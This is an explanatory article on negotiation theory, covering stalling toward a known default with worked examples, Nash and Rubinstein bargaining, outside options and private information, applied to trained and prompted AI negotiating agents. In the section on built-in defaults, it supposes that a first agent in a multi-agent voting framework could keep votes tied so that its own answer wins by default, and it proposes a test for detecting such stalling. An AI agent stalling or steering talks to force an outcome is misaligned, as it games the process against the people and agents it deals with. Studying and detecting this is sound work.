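# Stalling in AI negotiation when a known default follows failure

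## What is stalling toward a default?

In a negotiation, stalling means delaying, or making offers one expects to fail, because the available deals are worth less to the stalling party than the outcome without a deal. Stalling makes most sense when the parties know that outcome in advance, in which case it is called the default. For example, a union and an employer may know that last year's contract will continue if they don't agree, or two companies may know that an arbitrator will decide.

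Suppose two agents, A and B, have ten rounds to divide 100 units. In each round, one proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. If round ten ends without an acceptance, A gets 60 units, B gets 10, and the remaining 30 go to nobody. Both know these rules and payoffs from the start, a condition economists call complete information.

### The terms, on one example

The payoffs under the default, here (60, 10), are the disagreement point. The default gives A and B only 70 of the 100 units, so an agreement would give them 30 more in total, called the surplus. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains the idea with a house sale. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so they are effectively haggling over the £20,000 in between. For A and B, any split that gives A more than 60 and less than 90 leaves both better off than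 the default. An even split, the obvious first suggestion, would leave A 10 units worse off than the default.

A party's reservation value is the least it will accept in a deal, which is 60 for A and 10 for B. Its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", is the best it can get without a deal. In this example, the BATNAs are also 60 and 10, the same as the default payoffs. Both values can differ from the default payoff when a party has an outside option, which is a payoff it can take at any moment by leaving. For example, if a third party will pay A 65 for quitting in any round, A's BATNA and reservation value rise to 65, while the default still pays A 60.

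Muthoo's seller has an outside option if another buyer has made her a fixed offer, and taking that offer ends her talks with Mohan for good. A default works differently, because A cannot collect the 60 until the tenth round is over. An agent with a good outside option can leave in round one, but an agent with a good default has a reason to waste time, because it has to get through all ten rounds without agreeing to anything.

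Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish three ways for talks to fail: a player leaves for an outside option, a chance event breaks the talks off, or the talks go on forever. Each comes with its own payoffs, so "what you get if you fail" can mean three different numbers in one model. Their basic model puts no limit on how long the parties may bargain. A limit adds another way to fail, the timeout, and a timeout differs from a chance event in that a party can see it coming and wait for it. (A good default also tends to win A a larger share of any deal the two do sign, but that takes no delay at all.)

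### Four ways to end without a deal

Say that round ten has passed and A and B have signed nothing. At least four different stories fit.

A may have stalled. B kept proposing an even split and seemed unwilling to go above 55 for A, so A asked questions, reopened old points and waited for the 60 it would get by default. This made sense only while A doubted that B would ever offer it more than 60. A deal at 70 for A and 30 for B would have been better for both than the default.

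A may instead have held out for 80. B offered 65, which A preferred to the default of 60, but A refused and B never raised its offer. In that case, A wanted a deal but misjudged how far B would go.

Sometimes no deal can beat the default. If the default gave B 50 instead of 10, the two would need 110 units between them to beat it and would have only 100, so failing would be the right result and it would be sensible to walk away early. Agents can learn to do this. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a language model trained to bargain, partly on cases in which no price suited both sides. In those cases, its average score rose from −0.438 toward zero, the score for quitting, as the model learned to quit instead of forcing through purchases over its budget.

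Negotiators can also run out of time by accident. B may have planned to concede 70 in round eleven, not realizing that talks would end after round ten. With software agents, this can happen because the experimenter doesn't tell them the limit. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), talks end after 24 turns, but neither side's instructions mention this. If an untrained buyer reaches that limit, there is little reason to think it planned to.

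Asking whether extra time would have led to a deal helps to separate these cases. Five more rounds would probably have saved the deal B meant to offer in round eleven, and might have saved the one A lost by holding out. They would have made no difference where no deal was possible, and if A was stalling, it would have kept stalling through the extra rounds.

Research on people has a similar classification. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, call a failure to agree "wanted" if both sides see a benefit in it, "forced" if only one does and "unwanted" if neither does. When they asked people about their latest negotiation that had ended without a deal, 39% of the cases were forced, 17% wanted and 44% unwanted. These percentages are rough because they rest on people's own accounts of why a negotiation failed. Stalling is one way to force a failure, and storming out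 is another. Even when some deal would leave both parties better off, they may not both want one.

Experiments rarely leave much room for stalling. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched the text of more than 175 teaching exercises, many of which are also used in research, and found 3,055 words that suggested agreement and 232 that suggested failure. Some exercises also impose a heavy loss for ending without a deal. People who bargain under such instructions will seldom stall, however they behave elsewhere.

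Studies of AI agents also tend to group stalling with other failures. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), which studies language model agents bargaining on behalf of different organisations, counts a declared impasse as correct if no feasible deal existed and as a "search failure" if one did. A timeout without a deal counts as a search failure whether or not a deal was feasible. This scoring identifies the agents that rightly walked away. But agents that stalled, held out too long or lost track of the turns would all count as search failures, so a high rate of search failure is not evidence of stalling.

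### A test for stalling

We can tell that an agent is stalling if it delays more when the default payoffs change in its favour while the available deals and the clock stay the same. Testing A this way takes at least two games, each with 100 units and ten rounds. The default is (10, 10) in one version and (60, 10) in the other. If A takes as long in both, its slowness has some other cause, such as poor bargaining or a habit of long discussion.

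Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013), in *False Negotiations*, studied something close to this in people. They put 38 students in pairs, with one playing a high-tech company and the other a government agency, to negotiate a grant and hiring rules for a factory expansion. Each pair had three 20-minute chat sessions over a week. In some pairs, the company's player learned that the government official would soon retire and be replaced by someone easier to deal with, and the company's payoffs changed to match. The government's players got the same information in every pair. Nobody told the company's players how to behave, but they knew their worst result was the government breaking off the talks, so they could not just be rude and wait.

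Nine of the ten ordinary pairs reached an agreement, compared with two of the nine pairs in which the company was better off waiting. The companies that were better off waiting took about 60% longer than the others to answer messages, and more than twice as long in the last session. They made their first concrete offer after 27 minutes on average, against 17 for the others. When asked afterwards, they admitted to stalling on purpose, averaging 3.86 on a five-point scale, against 1.67 for the others.

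Government players mostly failed to notice when the other side was stalling. They rated how much it had stalled for time at 3.44 if it had a reason to wait and 3.00 if it had none, a difference well within chance for so few pairs. Even players who had sat through the whole negotiation could not reliably pick out the staller, which is a good reason to compare two versions of the game instead of looking for bad faith in one transcript.

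With only 19 pairs, the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap in agreements is too large to attribute to chance. An important difference from the 100-unit game is that the government in the study did not know the company had something better coming, whereas B knows this about A and can respond by offering A more than 60.

The test can mistake hard bargaining by A for stalling. A should accept 50 under the default (10, 10) but refuse it under (60, 10). With the higher default, A therefore has good reason to refuse more often, and more games will time out, even if A would gladly settle for 70. To tell this apart from stalling, one has to look at what A proposes. If A asks for 75 in every round, B would gain by accepting, so if B keeps refusing, the failure is at least as much B's doing. If A never proposes anything that leaves B with more than 10, A is not trying to reach a deal.

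A smaller problem is that moving from (10, 10) to (60, 10) shrinks the surplus from 80 to 30, so the two sides together lose less by failing. Comparing (10, 60) with (60, 10) keeps the surplus at 30 but also changes B's position, so B should be a program that follows the same script in both versions.

### Running out the clock and steering

A party can stall by using up time, or it can stay busy but propose only things that could not succeed. Glozman and colleagues saw both. A party can use up time by answering slowly, making its first offer late, or talking about other things. The companies with a reason to wait made about half as many statements on the actual terms as the others did (8.0 against 16.6).

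Other moves also steered the talks toward failure. By the end, the waiting companies were demanding grants of $333 million on average, compared with $231 million for the rest. Three of them made an early opening offer but asked for values that the rules did not allow, in one case a grant of $500 million. Four of the nine sent a representative who had no authority to sign anything, which none of the ordinary companies did. The waiting companies were also friendlier, making more than twice as many remarks about cooperation and shared benefits as the others.

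For A, running out the clock would mean refusing without a counteroffer or spending its turns on questions. Steering would mean proposing 95 for itself and 5 for B in every round. B will refuse because it gets 10 by waiting, but A will still look like an active negotiator on the record. Many bargainers open high and come down, so this offer proves little in round one, but it is harder to excuse in round ten. When the limit is a number of turns, a slow reply doesn't bring the default any closer, so the signs to look for in AI agents are empty turns and hopeless offers.

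### Defaults already built into AI systems

Two kinds of AI agent matter here, and they meet a default in different ways.

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. Its policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and it receives numerical rewards for its actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, called the return. No one has to explain the default to the agent, because every failed negotiation in training ends with a no-deal reward, and the policy adapts to it.

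A prompted language model agent is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) say in *Voting or Consensus?* that a language model becomes an agent when it has a defined way of planning, uses tools and has a memory that lasts from one step to the next. Prompting doesn't change the model. The agent's only information about the default and the deadline comes from its instructions and the conversation so far. Prompted agents overlap with agents trained by reinforcement learning, since developers can also train a language model this way, as in the 24-turn study.

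Anyone who trains a negotiator has to choose a default, knowingly or not. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, translates game theory's disagreement point into reinforcement learning as the return each agent gets if cooperation fails, which a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit". The default determines whether an agent can gain by stalling. If A's no-deal reward is 60 and its partners rarely offer more than 50, training will push A toward timeouts. If failure is worse than any possible deal, as it is for the sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, an agent that stalls only hurts itself, and the experiment doesn't show what it would do with a more favorable default.

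Defaults also exist in systems that were not built for negotiation. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) presents a framework called MALLM, in which several language model agents discuss a question and settle on one answer. Under its voting rules, the agents normally talk for three rounds and then vote. If the vote is tied, they talk for another round and vote again. If they pass the maximum number of rounds without a decision, "the solution of the first agent is used".

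The first agent corresponds to A in the running example. It has no reason to exploit this now, because the agents are all working on the same exam-style questions and none of them gains anything when its own answer wins. If each agent represented a different client, the first agent would have a reason to keep the vote tied until the rounds ran out, because it could then get its way without persuading anyone.

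Discussions can run out of rounds without a decision, at least under some voting rules. Kaesberg and colleagues had three agents discuss questions for at most five turns. Most discussions reached a decision in time, but with approval voting, where an agent may vote for as many answers as it likes, 59% ended without an agreed solution. The agents were too agreeable and often voted for every answer, which produced ties. Under a first-agent rule, the agent that spoke first would decide all of those questions, even though no agent had stalled.

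## How does a known default change the deal when everyone knows the payoffs?

A good default helps A even if A never waits for it. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect to get if each knows exactly what the other wants and neither is the better bargainer. His answer measures each person's gain over what they would have if the two didn't cooperate.

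### Nash's formula

Say a deal gives x units to A and y to B, while the default gives them d_A and d_B. Nash's solution is the deal that makes the product

(x − d_A) × (y − d_B)

as large as possible, leaving out deals that put either party below its default.

If the default is (0, 0), the solution is to split the 100 units 50/50. If the default is (60, 10), the solution is 75/25. Each party then gains 15 units over the default, and the product of their gains is 225, compared with 200 for a 70/30 or 80/20 split. The second default moves 25 units from B to A, and A doesn't have to waste any rounds to get them.

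When the parties are dividing something like money, the formula gives each its default payoff plus half of the surplus. A's share is then (100 + d_A − d_B)/2. Raising A's default by ten units adds five to A's share, and so does lowering B's default by ten.

But A gains less from signing as its default payoff rises. It gains 50 units by agreeing when the default is (0, 0) and 15 when it is (60, 10). At (85, 10), A would get 87.5 from the deal, only 2.5 more than its default. In theory that is still enough reason to sign, but a legal bill of 3 units would exceed that gain.

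Nash derived the formula from a few axioms. The parties won't settle on a deal if another one would be better for both (efficiency). If their positions are identical, they gain equally (symmetry). The units used to measure each party's satisfaction don't affect the deal. And removing deals the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

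A and B have 30 units to share beyond the default, and their positions are identical when gains are measured from it, so efficiency and symmetry are enough to give each of them 15. The other two conditions deal with asymmetric cases. Nash rescales each side's units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal then gives the two sides more than 2 in total, so all the available deals fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which (1, 1) is the obvious answer. Removing the deals that aren't actually available doesn't change that answer.

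In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5. If they could also pay each other, and a point were worth the same amount of money to both, Bill would keep the ball, which he values more than Jack does, and pay Jack 5 points' worth of money instead. Each would then gain 9. Being able to pay each other therefore changes both the total gain and how it is split.

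### Working back from round ten

Nash's formula does not include time, so it cannot be used to predict when A and B will agree. Game theorists work that out by reasoning backwards from the last round, a method called backward induction. Binmore and colleagues credit the economist Ingolf Ståhl with the first study of alternating offers, which used this method.

Suppose A makes the last offer, in round ten. B gets 10 if it refuses, so it should accept 10 or slightly more, and A can keep 90. Both know this in round nine, so A will refuse anything below 90 and B anything below 10. The only split both will accept is 90 for A and 10 for B. The same holds in every earlier round, no matter who proposes. If B makes the last offer instead, A will accept 60 and B can keep 40.

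Whoever makes the last offer therefore takes the whole surplus of 30. If a coin flip just before round ten decides who makes it, A has an equal chance of getting 90 or 60, so A can expect 75 on average and B can expect 25. This is Nash's solution again, and parties who care only about averages will accept 75/25 in any earlier round. Parties who dislike gambling have a reason to sign before the flip.

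B could announce that it will refuse anything under 30 in the last round, but A has no reason to believe this. Once A has offered 12, refusing would cost B 2 units. Backward induction ignores threats that a party wouldn't want to carry out when the time came. A set of plans that passes this test at every point of the game is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. (Things change if B can bind itself in advance or if A doesn't know B's payoffs.)

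Neither side loses anything by waiting in this game. If A has the last offer, it gets 90 whether they sign in round one or round ten, so it could spend nine rounds demanding 95. A last-minute deal is therefore consistent with theory, and signing in round ten isn't evidence of stalling if waiting doesn't reduce the payoffs. But theory still predicts a deal, because in round ten A can offer B 11, which B prefers to 10, and keep 89 instead of 60.

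With a deadline, A and B can be indifferent about which of the ten rounds they agree in and still care a lot about agreeing by the tenth. Binmore and colleagues quote the economist John Cross's remark that if the parties didn't care when they agreed, they wouldn't care whether they agreed at all. That remark makes sense for talks that can go on forever.

### When deals shrink and the default does not

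Waiting usually reduces the value of a deal. Suppose the 100 units shrink by 5 after every round while the default stays at (60, 10), a total of 70. Round six is the last in which a deal can beat the default, because 75 units remain. In round seven a deal can only match the default's total, and from round eight on it falls short.

Let A propose in odd rounds and B in even ones. Each proposer gives the other party what it would get by waiting and keeps the rest. Starting from round six and working upwards:

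| Round | Units left | Proposer | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75 | B | 60 | 15 |
| 5 | 80 | A | 65 | 15 |
| 4 | 85 | B | 65 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | A | 70 | 20 |
| 2 | 95 | B | 70 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | A | 75 | 25 |

A and B should now agree to a 75/25 split in round one, whichever of them proposes first. In each round, the proposer keeps the 5 units that would be lost in another round of talks. Each party proposes in three of the six rounds that matter, so each gains 15 units.

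A would lose 15 units by waiting for the default, so even here it has no reason to stall. But if the two waste seven rounds, A is right to refuse every offer after that, because no remaining deal is one that both would prefer to the default. Someone who reads only rounds eight to ten would see sensible refusals, but whether A caused the failure depends on what it did in the first six.

The result is different if waiting also lowers the value of the default. Suppose each unit loses 10% of its value for every round a party has to wait, including units from the default, which arrive one round after round ten. A deal in round ten would then still be worth more than the default, so the parties never lose the chance to agree. The default also matters less in round one because it is far away. With alternating offers, A gets about 55 if B makes the last offer, compared with 60 when units keep their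 value. If A makes the last offer, it gets about 62, compared with 90.

### Talks without a deadline

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved the version with no last round, in which the parties take turns making offers until one accepts. They get nothing until they agree, and a unit received one round later is worth only δ units today. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 for a patient party.

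Every proposer faces the same situation, so the split can be found without a last round to work back from. Suppose the proposer always keeps a fraction s of the total. The other party could refuse, become the proposer in the next round and keep s itself, which is worth δs today. The proposer therefore has to offer δs, and since s + δs = 1, s = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 the split is about 53/47, and it gets closer to 50/50 as the parties become more patient.

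A party also gets a larger share if it is more patient. If A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.9, A gets about 69 of the 100 units when it makes the first offer.

Under Rubinstein's assumptions this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the parties agree immediately. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) gives detailed proofs for models of this kind. The result is fragile, though. Binmore and colleagues point out that any split can be an equilibrium if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and their discount factors are above 0.99. The same would hold for very patient agents dividing 100 indivisible units. And if both parties lose the same small fixed amount each round, instead of a percentage, some equilibria involve delay even with complete information.

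Where a payoff like (60, 10) enters such a model depends on why the parties want to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons, impatience and fear that the talks will collapse. As these pressures become very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution in both models, but the disagreement point differs between them.

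Suppose the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a 10% chance that an outside event ends the talks and leaves them with (60, 10). The responder can expect 90% of the proposer's gain by refusing, so they divide the surplus of 30 into 15.8 for the proposer and 14.2 for the responder. A gets just under 76 if it proposes first and just over 74 if B does. As the risk per round shrinks, A's payoff approaches 75, so (60, 10) should be the disagreement point.

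If impatience is the only pressure, the disagreement point is zero, because the parties would get nothing by arguing forever. A's share then approaches 50.

The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues also covers negotiations where talks may break down and the parties discount the future. If talks break down at rate λ and a party discounts the future at rate ρ, its disagreement payoff is its breakdown payoff multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ). When λ and ρ are equal, breakdown payoffs of (60, 10) give disagreement payoffs of (30, 5), and A gets 62.5.

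A default with a fixed deadline resembles a risk of collapse more than it resembles endless arguing, because it arrives without anyone choosing it. It has its full effect on the deal if the parties don't mind waiting for it, and a smaller effect if they do, as in the example where A's share fell from 60 to 55.

### An outside option of the same size

A payoff that A can get only by leaving works differently. Suppose A and B, both very patient, bargain over 100 units as in Rubinstein's model, and someone else is willing to give A 40 units at any time. A may threaten to leave unless B gives it 65. B can ignore the threat because A would get only 40 by leaving and can expect 50 by staying, so they still split 50/50.

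If A's other offer is worth 60, B has to match it, and A gets 60, not 60 plus half of what remains. Economists call this the outside option principle. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) explain that an outside option changes the usual division only if it improves a party's payoff, and that party then gets exactly what the option is worth.

If the 40 units are now A's payoff under the default and B's default payoff is still 10, Nash's solution gives A (100 + 40 − 10)/2, or 65. The table shows A's share of the deal for a few other values of A's default payoff, with B's kept at 10.

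| A's payoff without a deal | A's share if it must leave to get it | A's share if it is the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 40 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 75 |
| 80 | 80 | 85 |

For any payoff between 10 and 90, A does better if the payoff comes as a default than if A has to walk away to get it. A would lose by leaving for 40 when 50 is available, so its threat to leave is not credible. A default needs no threat because it takes effect automatically if the parties don't agree in time. So a negotiator told "your BATNA is 40" also needs to know whether it has to walk away to get the 40.

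The principle depends on when the rules let a party leave. It holds if a party can leave only after turning down an offer, because the other side then always has a last chance to keep it at the table. Binmore and colleagues report that if a party can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, as when someone hangs up the phone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them the threat "take it or I'm gone" works.

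The principle can also fail if the outside option is itself a negotiation. Abreu and Manea study a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. If the good is worth 100 to one buyer and 60 to the other, the principle predicts that the first buyer gets it for about 60. But when the parties are very patient, the game has subgame-perfect equilibria at every price from 50 to 100, and some involve costly delay.

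In the high-price cases, the first buyer agrees to pay a lot because refusing would lead the seller to bargain unsuccessfully with the second buyer for a while. The seller is willing to do this because its prospects improve with each failed round. To restore the predicted price, Abreu and Manea add two conditions. The first is that a buyer's relative chance of trading can't rise sharply just because talks with that buyer failed. The second is that the seller doesn't approach a buyer hoping that talks will fail.

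So one party can want talks to fail even under complete information. In this model, though, that depends on fairly elaborate expectations about what each failure will lead to. A default with fixed payoffs leaves less room for such expectations, because nobody has to bargain over what it is worth.

### When A prefers the default to every deal

With a default of (60, 10) and 100 units to divide freely, there is always a deal that A would prefer to the default. A has a good reason to stall only if no such deal is available. Nash excluded that case by considering only situations in which both people could gain.

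This can happen because the default is already efficient, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. For example, a default of (60, 40) already splits all 100 units between the two sides. A contract renewal may be like this if the old terms still suit the business and the two sides are only negotiating over who gets more.

A default can also be A's best result when it is worth much less in total than the available deals, if the parties can't divide those deals or compensate each other. Suppose A and B have to choose between two packages, one worth 55 units to A and 45 to B, the other worth 45 to A and 55 to B. The default gives A 60 and B 10. Each package is worth 100 in total and the default only 70, but A gets 5 more from the default than from its better package. B gets 35 or 45 less from the default, depending on the package it is compared with.

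Flipping a coin between the packages doesn't help, because it gives A 50 on average. If B could add 20 units of its own to A's better package, they would be back at 75/25, and any payment between 5 and 35 would leave both better off than the default. But if the rules forbid payments, or B has nothing that A wants, A should let the time run out.

This is stalling in the full sense. A doesn't need to deceive B, and B can't prevent the stalling by knowing A's payoffs. The problem is which deals are available. If someone adds a third package worth 65 to A and 35 to B, A again has a reason to sign, and so does B.

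Theory gives little basis for predicting how A will use the ten rounds, because letting them run out and steering lead to the same 60 units.

### When the old terms pay out during the talks

So far A has had to wait until after round ten for its 60 units. But in many negotiations, such as wage talks held while the old contract still runs, the default already applies during the talks.

In another version of the example, the ten rounds are ten days. A and B can earn a total of 10 units a day under new terms. Until they agree, A gets 6 units a day and B gets 1 under the old terms. If they never agree, A ends up with 60 and B with 10, as before.

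Getting the default early doesn't by itself make delay attractive. If the parties can choose any new terms, A should still sign on the first day. Each day of delay loses 3 units, and with an even split of the surplus A would earn 7.5 a day, or 75 in all.

But suppose they can only choose between the two packages from before, which now give A 5.5 or 4.5 units a day. Each day of delay then gains A at least half a unit, even if A later signs. If A gives in after five days and takes the better package, it gets 5 × 6 + 5 × 5.5 = 57.5 units, compared with 55 for signing at once. When the default arrives only after round ten, stalling for five rounds and then signing gains A nothing. When payoffs arrive daily, A can gain from stalling briefly, even if there is no deadline.

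Binmore and colleagues apply the same reasoning to wage talks. They argue that if the union is on strike, the disagreement payoffs should be what the two sides receive while the strike lasts. Many economists had instead used what each side could get by leaving for good. If the union keeps working during the talks, the disagreement payoffs are the old wage and the old profit, so a firm that likes the old wage is in A's position.

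Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, let the union decide in each period whether to strike. Although both sides are rational and fully informed, in some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before they settle. This is possible because the game also has a high-wage and a low-wage equilibrium. Both sides expect the low wage from then on if the union ends the strike early, and the high wage if the firm departs from the equilibrium.

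The union in this model isn't stalling, because it gives up the old wage during a strike to get a higher one later, which is closer to holding out. The firm, however, can have a reason to stall. The union's toughest plan is to strike when the firm rejects its offer, but to keep working at the old wage when it rejects the firm's offer. So when it is the firm's turn to propose, the firm can get another period at the old wage by making an offer the union will reject. This can benefit the firm if the union is the more patient side.

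Houba and Wen, in *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, found that when one side is more patient than the other, delay can be better for both than many immediate agreements. To see how, suppose a firm and a union share 10 units a year for two years, and the old terms give 6 to the firm and 4 to the union. The firm counts second-year units at half their value, and the union counts them at nine-tenths.

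If the firm and the union sign an even split right away, the firm's total payoff is worth 7.5 and the union's is worth 9.5. If they keep the old terms for a year and then switch to 3.5 for the firm and 6.5 for the union, the totals are worth 7.75 and 9.85. Both gain because the impatient firm gets its money early and the patient union gets more later. A contract signed on the first day could do the same by setting different terms for each year, so waiting helps only because the contract fixes a single wage.

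When both sides keep receiving payoffs under the old terms during the talks, a side's best offer may be one that is sure to be rejected. Houba and Wen (2014), in *Backward induction and unacceptable offers*, show that finding each side's best and worst equilibrium can require including such offers. The ten-round game with 100 divisible units can be solved without them, because the proposer always has an acceptable offer that is at least as good for itself.

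## Why would negotiators let time run out when a deal would suit both?

One reason is that a party may not know how little the other would accept. Suppose A still gets 60 if the talks fail, but B gets either 10 or 30 with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes the last demand in round ten.

If A demands 70, B keeps 30 and accepts in either case (assuming it says yes when it is indifferent). If A demands 90, B keeps 10 and accepts only if its default is worth 10. A then gets 90 half the time and its default of 60 the other half, averaging 75. That is better than a certain 70, so A demands 90. Half of these negotiations therefore time out, even though a 65/35 deal would always leave both better off than the default.

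If A's default were worth 0, demanding 90 would bring only 45 on average, so A would take the safe 70. A would demand 90 only if its default were worth more than 50, because at 50 that demand also averages 70 (half of 90 plus half of 50).

### The hold-out inequality

Let h be the high demand, q the chance that B accepts it, d what A gets by default and s the safe deal. A party that cares only about averages should hold out if

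q·h + (1 − q)·d > s.

Solving for d gives the switch point, (s − q·h)/(1 − q), which is 50 in the example. Solving for q gives the chance of acceptance that A needs before the high demand is worth the risk, (s − d)/(h − d). This chance falls quickly as the default improves:

| A's default | Average from demanding 90 | Chance of acceptance needed to beat a safe 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 78% |
| 30 | 60 | 67% |
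| 50 | 70 | 50% |
| 60 | 75 | 33% |

With a default of 60, A gains an average of 5 units from the gamble and B loses an average of 10. Neither side gets the other 5, because half the time B's default is 30, which makes the default worth 10 units less in total than a deal.

A is holding out here, which is different from stalling. It hopes B will accept 90, but it would rather have 70 than the default. If A wanted the talks to fail, it would demand 95, which B would refuse in either case. The better default has produced more timeouts even though A doesn't want one.

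### Why B can't just tell A

A would learn nothing if B said that its default is worth 30. B would say the same if its default were worth 10, because it would gain 20 units if A believed it.

In this example, a rule fixing the split at 70/30 would solve the problem, because A and B would then agree every time. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in many situations no rule can solve it. They consider a seller and a buyer who each know their own value for an object but not the other's. The possible values are spread continuously over two overlapping ranges, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. No outsider adds money, and either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure leads to a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

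The proof covers every possible procedure by studying only those in which honesty is each party's best strategy. This is enough because, for any set of rules, one can imagine a broker who asks both parties for their true values and then does what each would have done under those rules. Neither gains by lying, because the broker already plays their best strategy for them. But honesty is best only if a seller with a low value earns more than a seller with a high one, and a buyer with a high value more than a buyer with a low one. Together, these rewards add up to more than the trades bring in.

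Myerson and Satterthwaite work this out for a buyer and seller whose values are equally likely to be anywhere in the same range, such as 0 to 100. Under the best possible rules, the object changes hands only if the buyer values it at least 25 more than the seller does. One simple way to achieve this is to have both write down a price and trade at the average of the two if the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at 40 will ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 will offer about 48. They don't trade, although a sale would have made them better off by 20 in total.

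The parties fail to make 44% of worthwhile trades. These are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get 84% of the available gains. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to pay them a subsidy as large as the average gain from trading.

The seller keeps the object if the talks fail, so a seller who values it more has a better default. A seller who values it at 20 trades with 55% of buyers, and one who values it at 60 trades with 15%. The seller with the better default fails to trade more often, but the extra failures are all cases where no deal would have suited both sides. Each seller fails to trade with 25% of all buyers even though a deal would have suited both.

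The theorem doesn't model time, so it predicts failure rather than delay. Its result also depends on how the values are distributed. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. The example in which B's default is 10 or 30 is an exception for a similar reason, and its failures come from A's right to make the last demand.

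Private information also makes AI experiments harder to interpret. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave each language model a secret price limit and found that even the strongest models missed some worthwhile trades. They cite Myerson and Satterthwaite as background for this finding. Both sides got zero if they reached no deal, so neither had a favourable default to wait for, and the missed trades are not evidence of stalling.

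### Coming down before the deadline

A's gamble becomes harder if A can make demands in more than one round. Suppose A demands 90 in round nine. If every B with a default of 10 accepted, A would infer from a refusal that B's default was 30, and would ask for only 70 in round ten. Bs with a default of 10 therefore can't all accept in round nine, because any of them could foresee this and refuse, getting 30 a round later instead of 10.

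The severity of this problem depends on A's own default. With a default of 60, A will repeat its demand for 90 in round ten if the chance that B will accept is at least a third. Up to half of the Bs with a default of 10 can therefore accept in round nine without making A lower its demand. If A's default were 0, A would repeat the demand only if the chance of acceptance were at least 78%, so B could be sure that A would come down to 70. The higher default makes A's refusal to come down believable, which gets A better terms from a B with a default of 10 but leads to more timeouts with a B whose default is 30.

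William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied longer sequences of offers in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (2013). A seller keeps naming prices to a buyer whose valuation it doesn't know. If the seller can change its price very often, some buyers agree gradually, and then a whole group agrees at the deadline. This deadline effect occurs even though all parties behave rationally.

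### Offers that may arrive too late

The last offer is valuable even when A and B know everything about each other, because whoever makes it can take the whole surplus. Each therefore wants to make the last offer, and when talks run on a clock instead of in numbered rounds, each can try to do so by waiting. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) adds a random delay before an offer reaches the other side, so if a party waits too long, its offer may arrive after the deadline.

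In the model's equilibrium, the players wait at first, then make and reject offers. They agree late and sometimes miss the deadline. The expected split of the surplus is close to even.

A rough calculation suggests that a better default gets A better terms but gives it no more reason to risk running out of time. Suppose A can settle now for 75, which is Nash's solution for the default (60, 10), or send a demand for 90 at the last moment. If the message is late with probability m, waiting gives A an expected 90(1 − m) + 60m, which is more than 75 if m is below one half. If A's default is 0 instead, Nash's solution gives it 45 and waiting gives it an expected 90(1 − m), which is again better if m is below one half. In the hold-out inequality, the better default raises both d and s, and the two effects cancel.

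This depends on B adjusting its offers to A's default. If B offered A 65 in both cases, then with a default of 60, A would accept up to an 83% risk of missing the deadline, compared with only 28% with a default of 0. So a high default can cause timeouts if the opponent ignores it.

Parties can also miss a deadline because they don't know how much time is left. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, Wittbrodt (2025) studies two parties who choose between two courses of action and cannot compensate each other. A party that has lost track of time may rationally refuse a final offer because, as far as it knows, it could still get its preferred action. This leads to delay and last-minute deals even though neither party wants the talks to fail. The situation resembles the language model study in which the agents weren't told that talks would end after 24 turns.

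### Offers that can't be taken back

A union leader who has publicly turned down a 4% raise can hardly come back to the members with 3%. Fershtman and Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment*, assume that neither side can accept an offer worse than one it has already rejected. Under this assumption, the parties delay agreement until the deadline if they are patient enough.

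In the ten-round game, both sides stall because each can expect more from refusing an early offer than from accepting it. The known default is again (60, 10), and a coin flip decides who makes the last offer. If A offers B 25 units in round one and B refuses, B can't accept less than 25 later, and A knows this. In round ten, B gets 25 if A makes the offer and 40 if B makes it, so B can expect 32.5 by refusing. The same reasoning leads B to refuse anything below 40 and A to refuse anything below 90. They can't both have that much, so they don't agree until round ten.

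Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2007) attribute the delay to this kind of commitment combined with a deadline. Each time a party refuses an offer, it secures a guaranteed minimum without losing anything, which makes early offers unattractive to the party making them.

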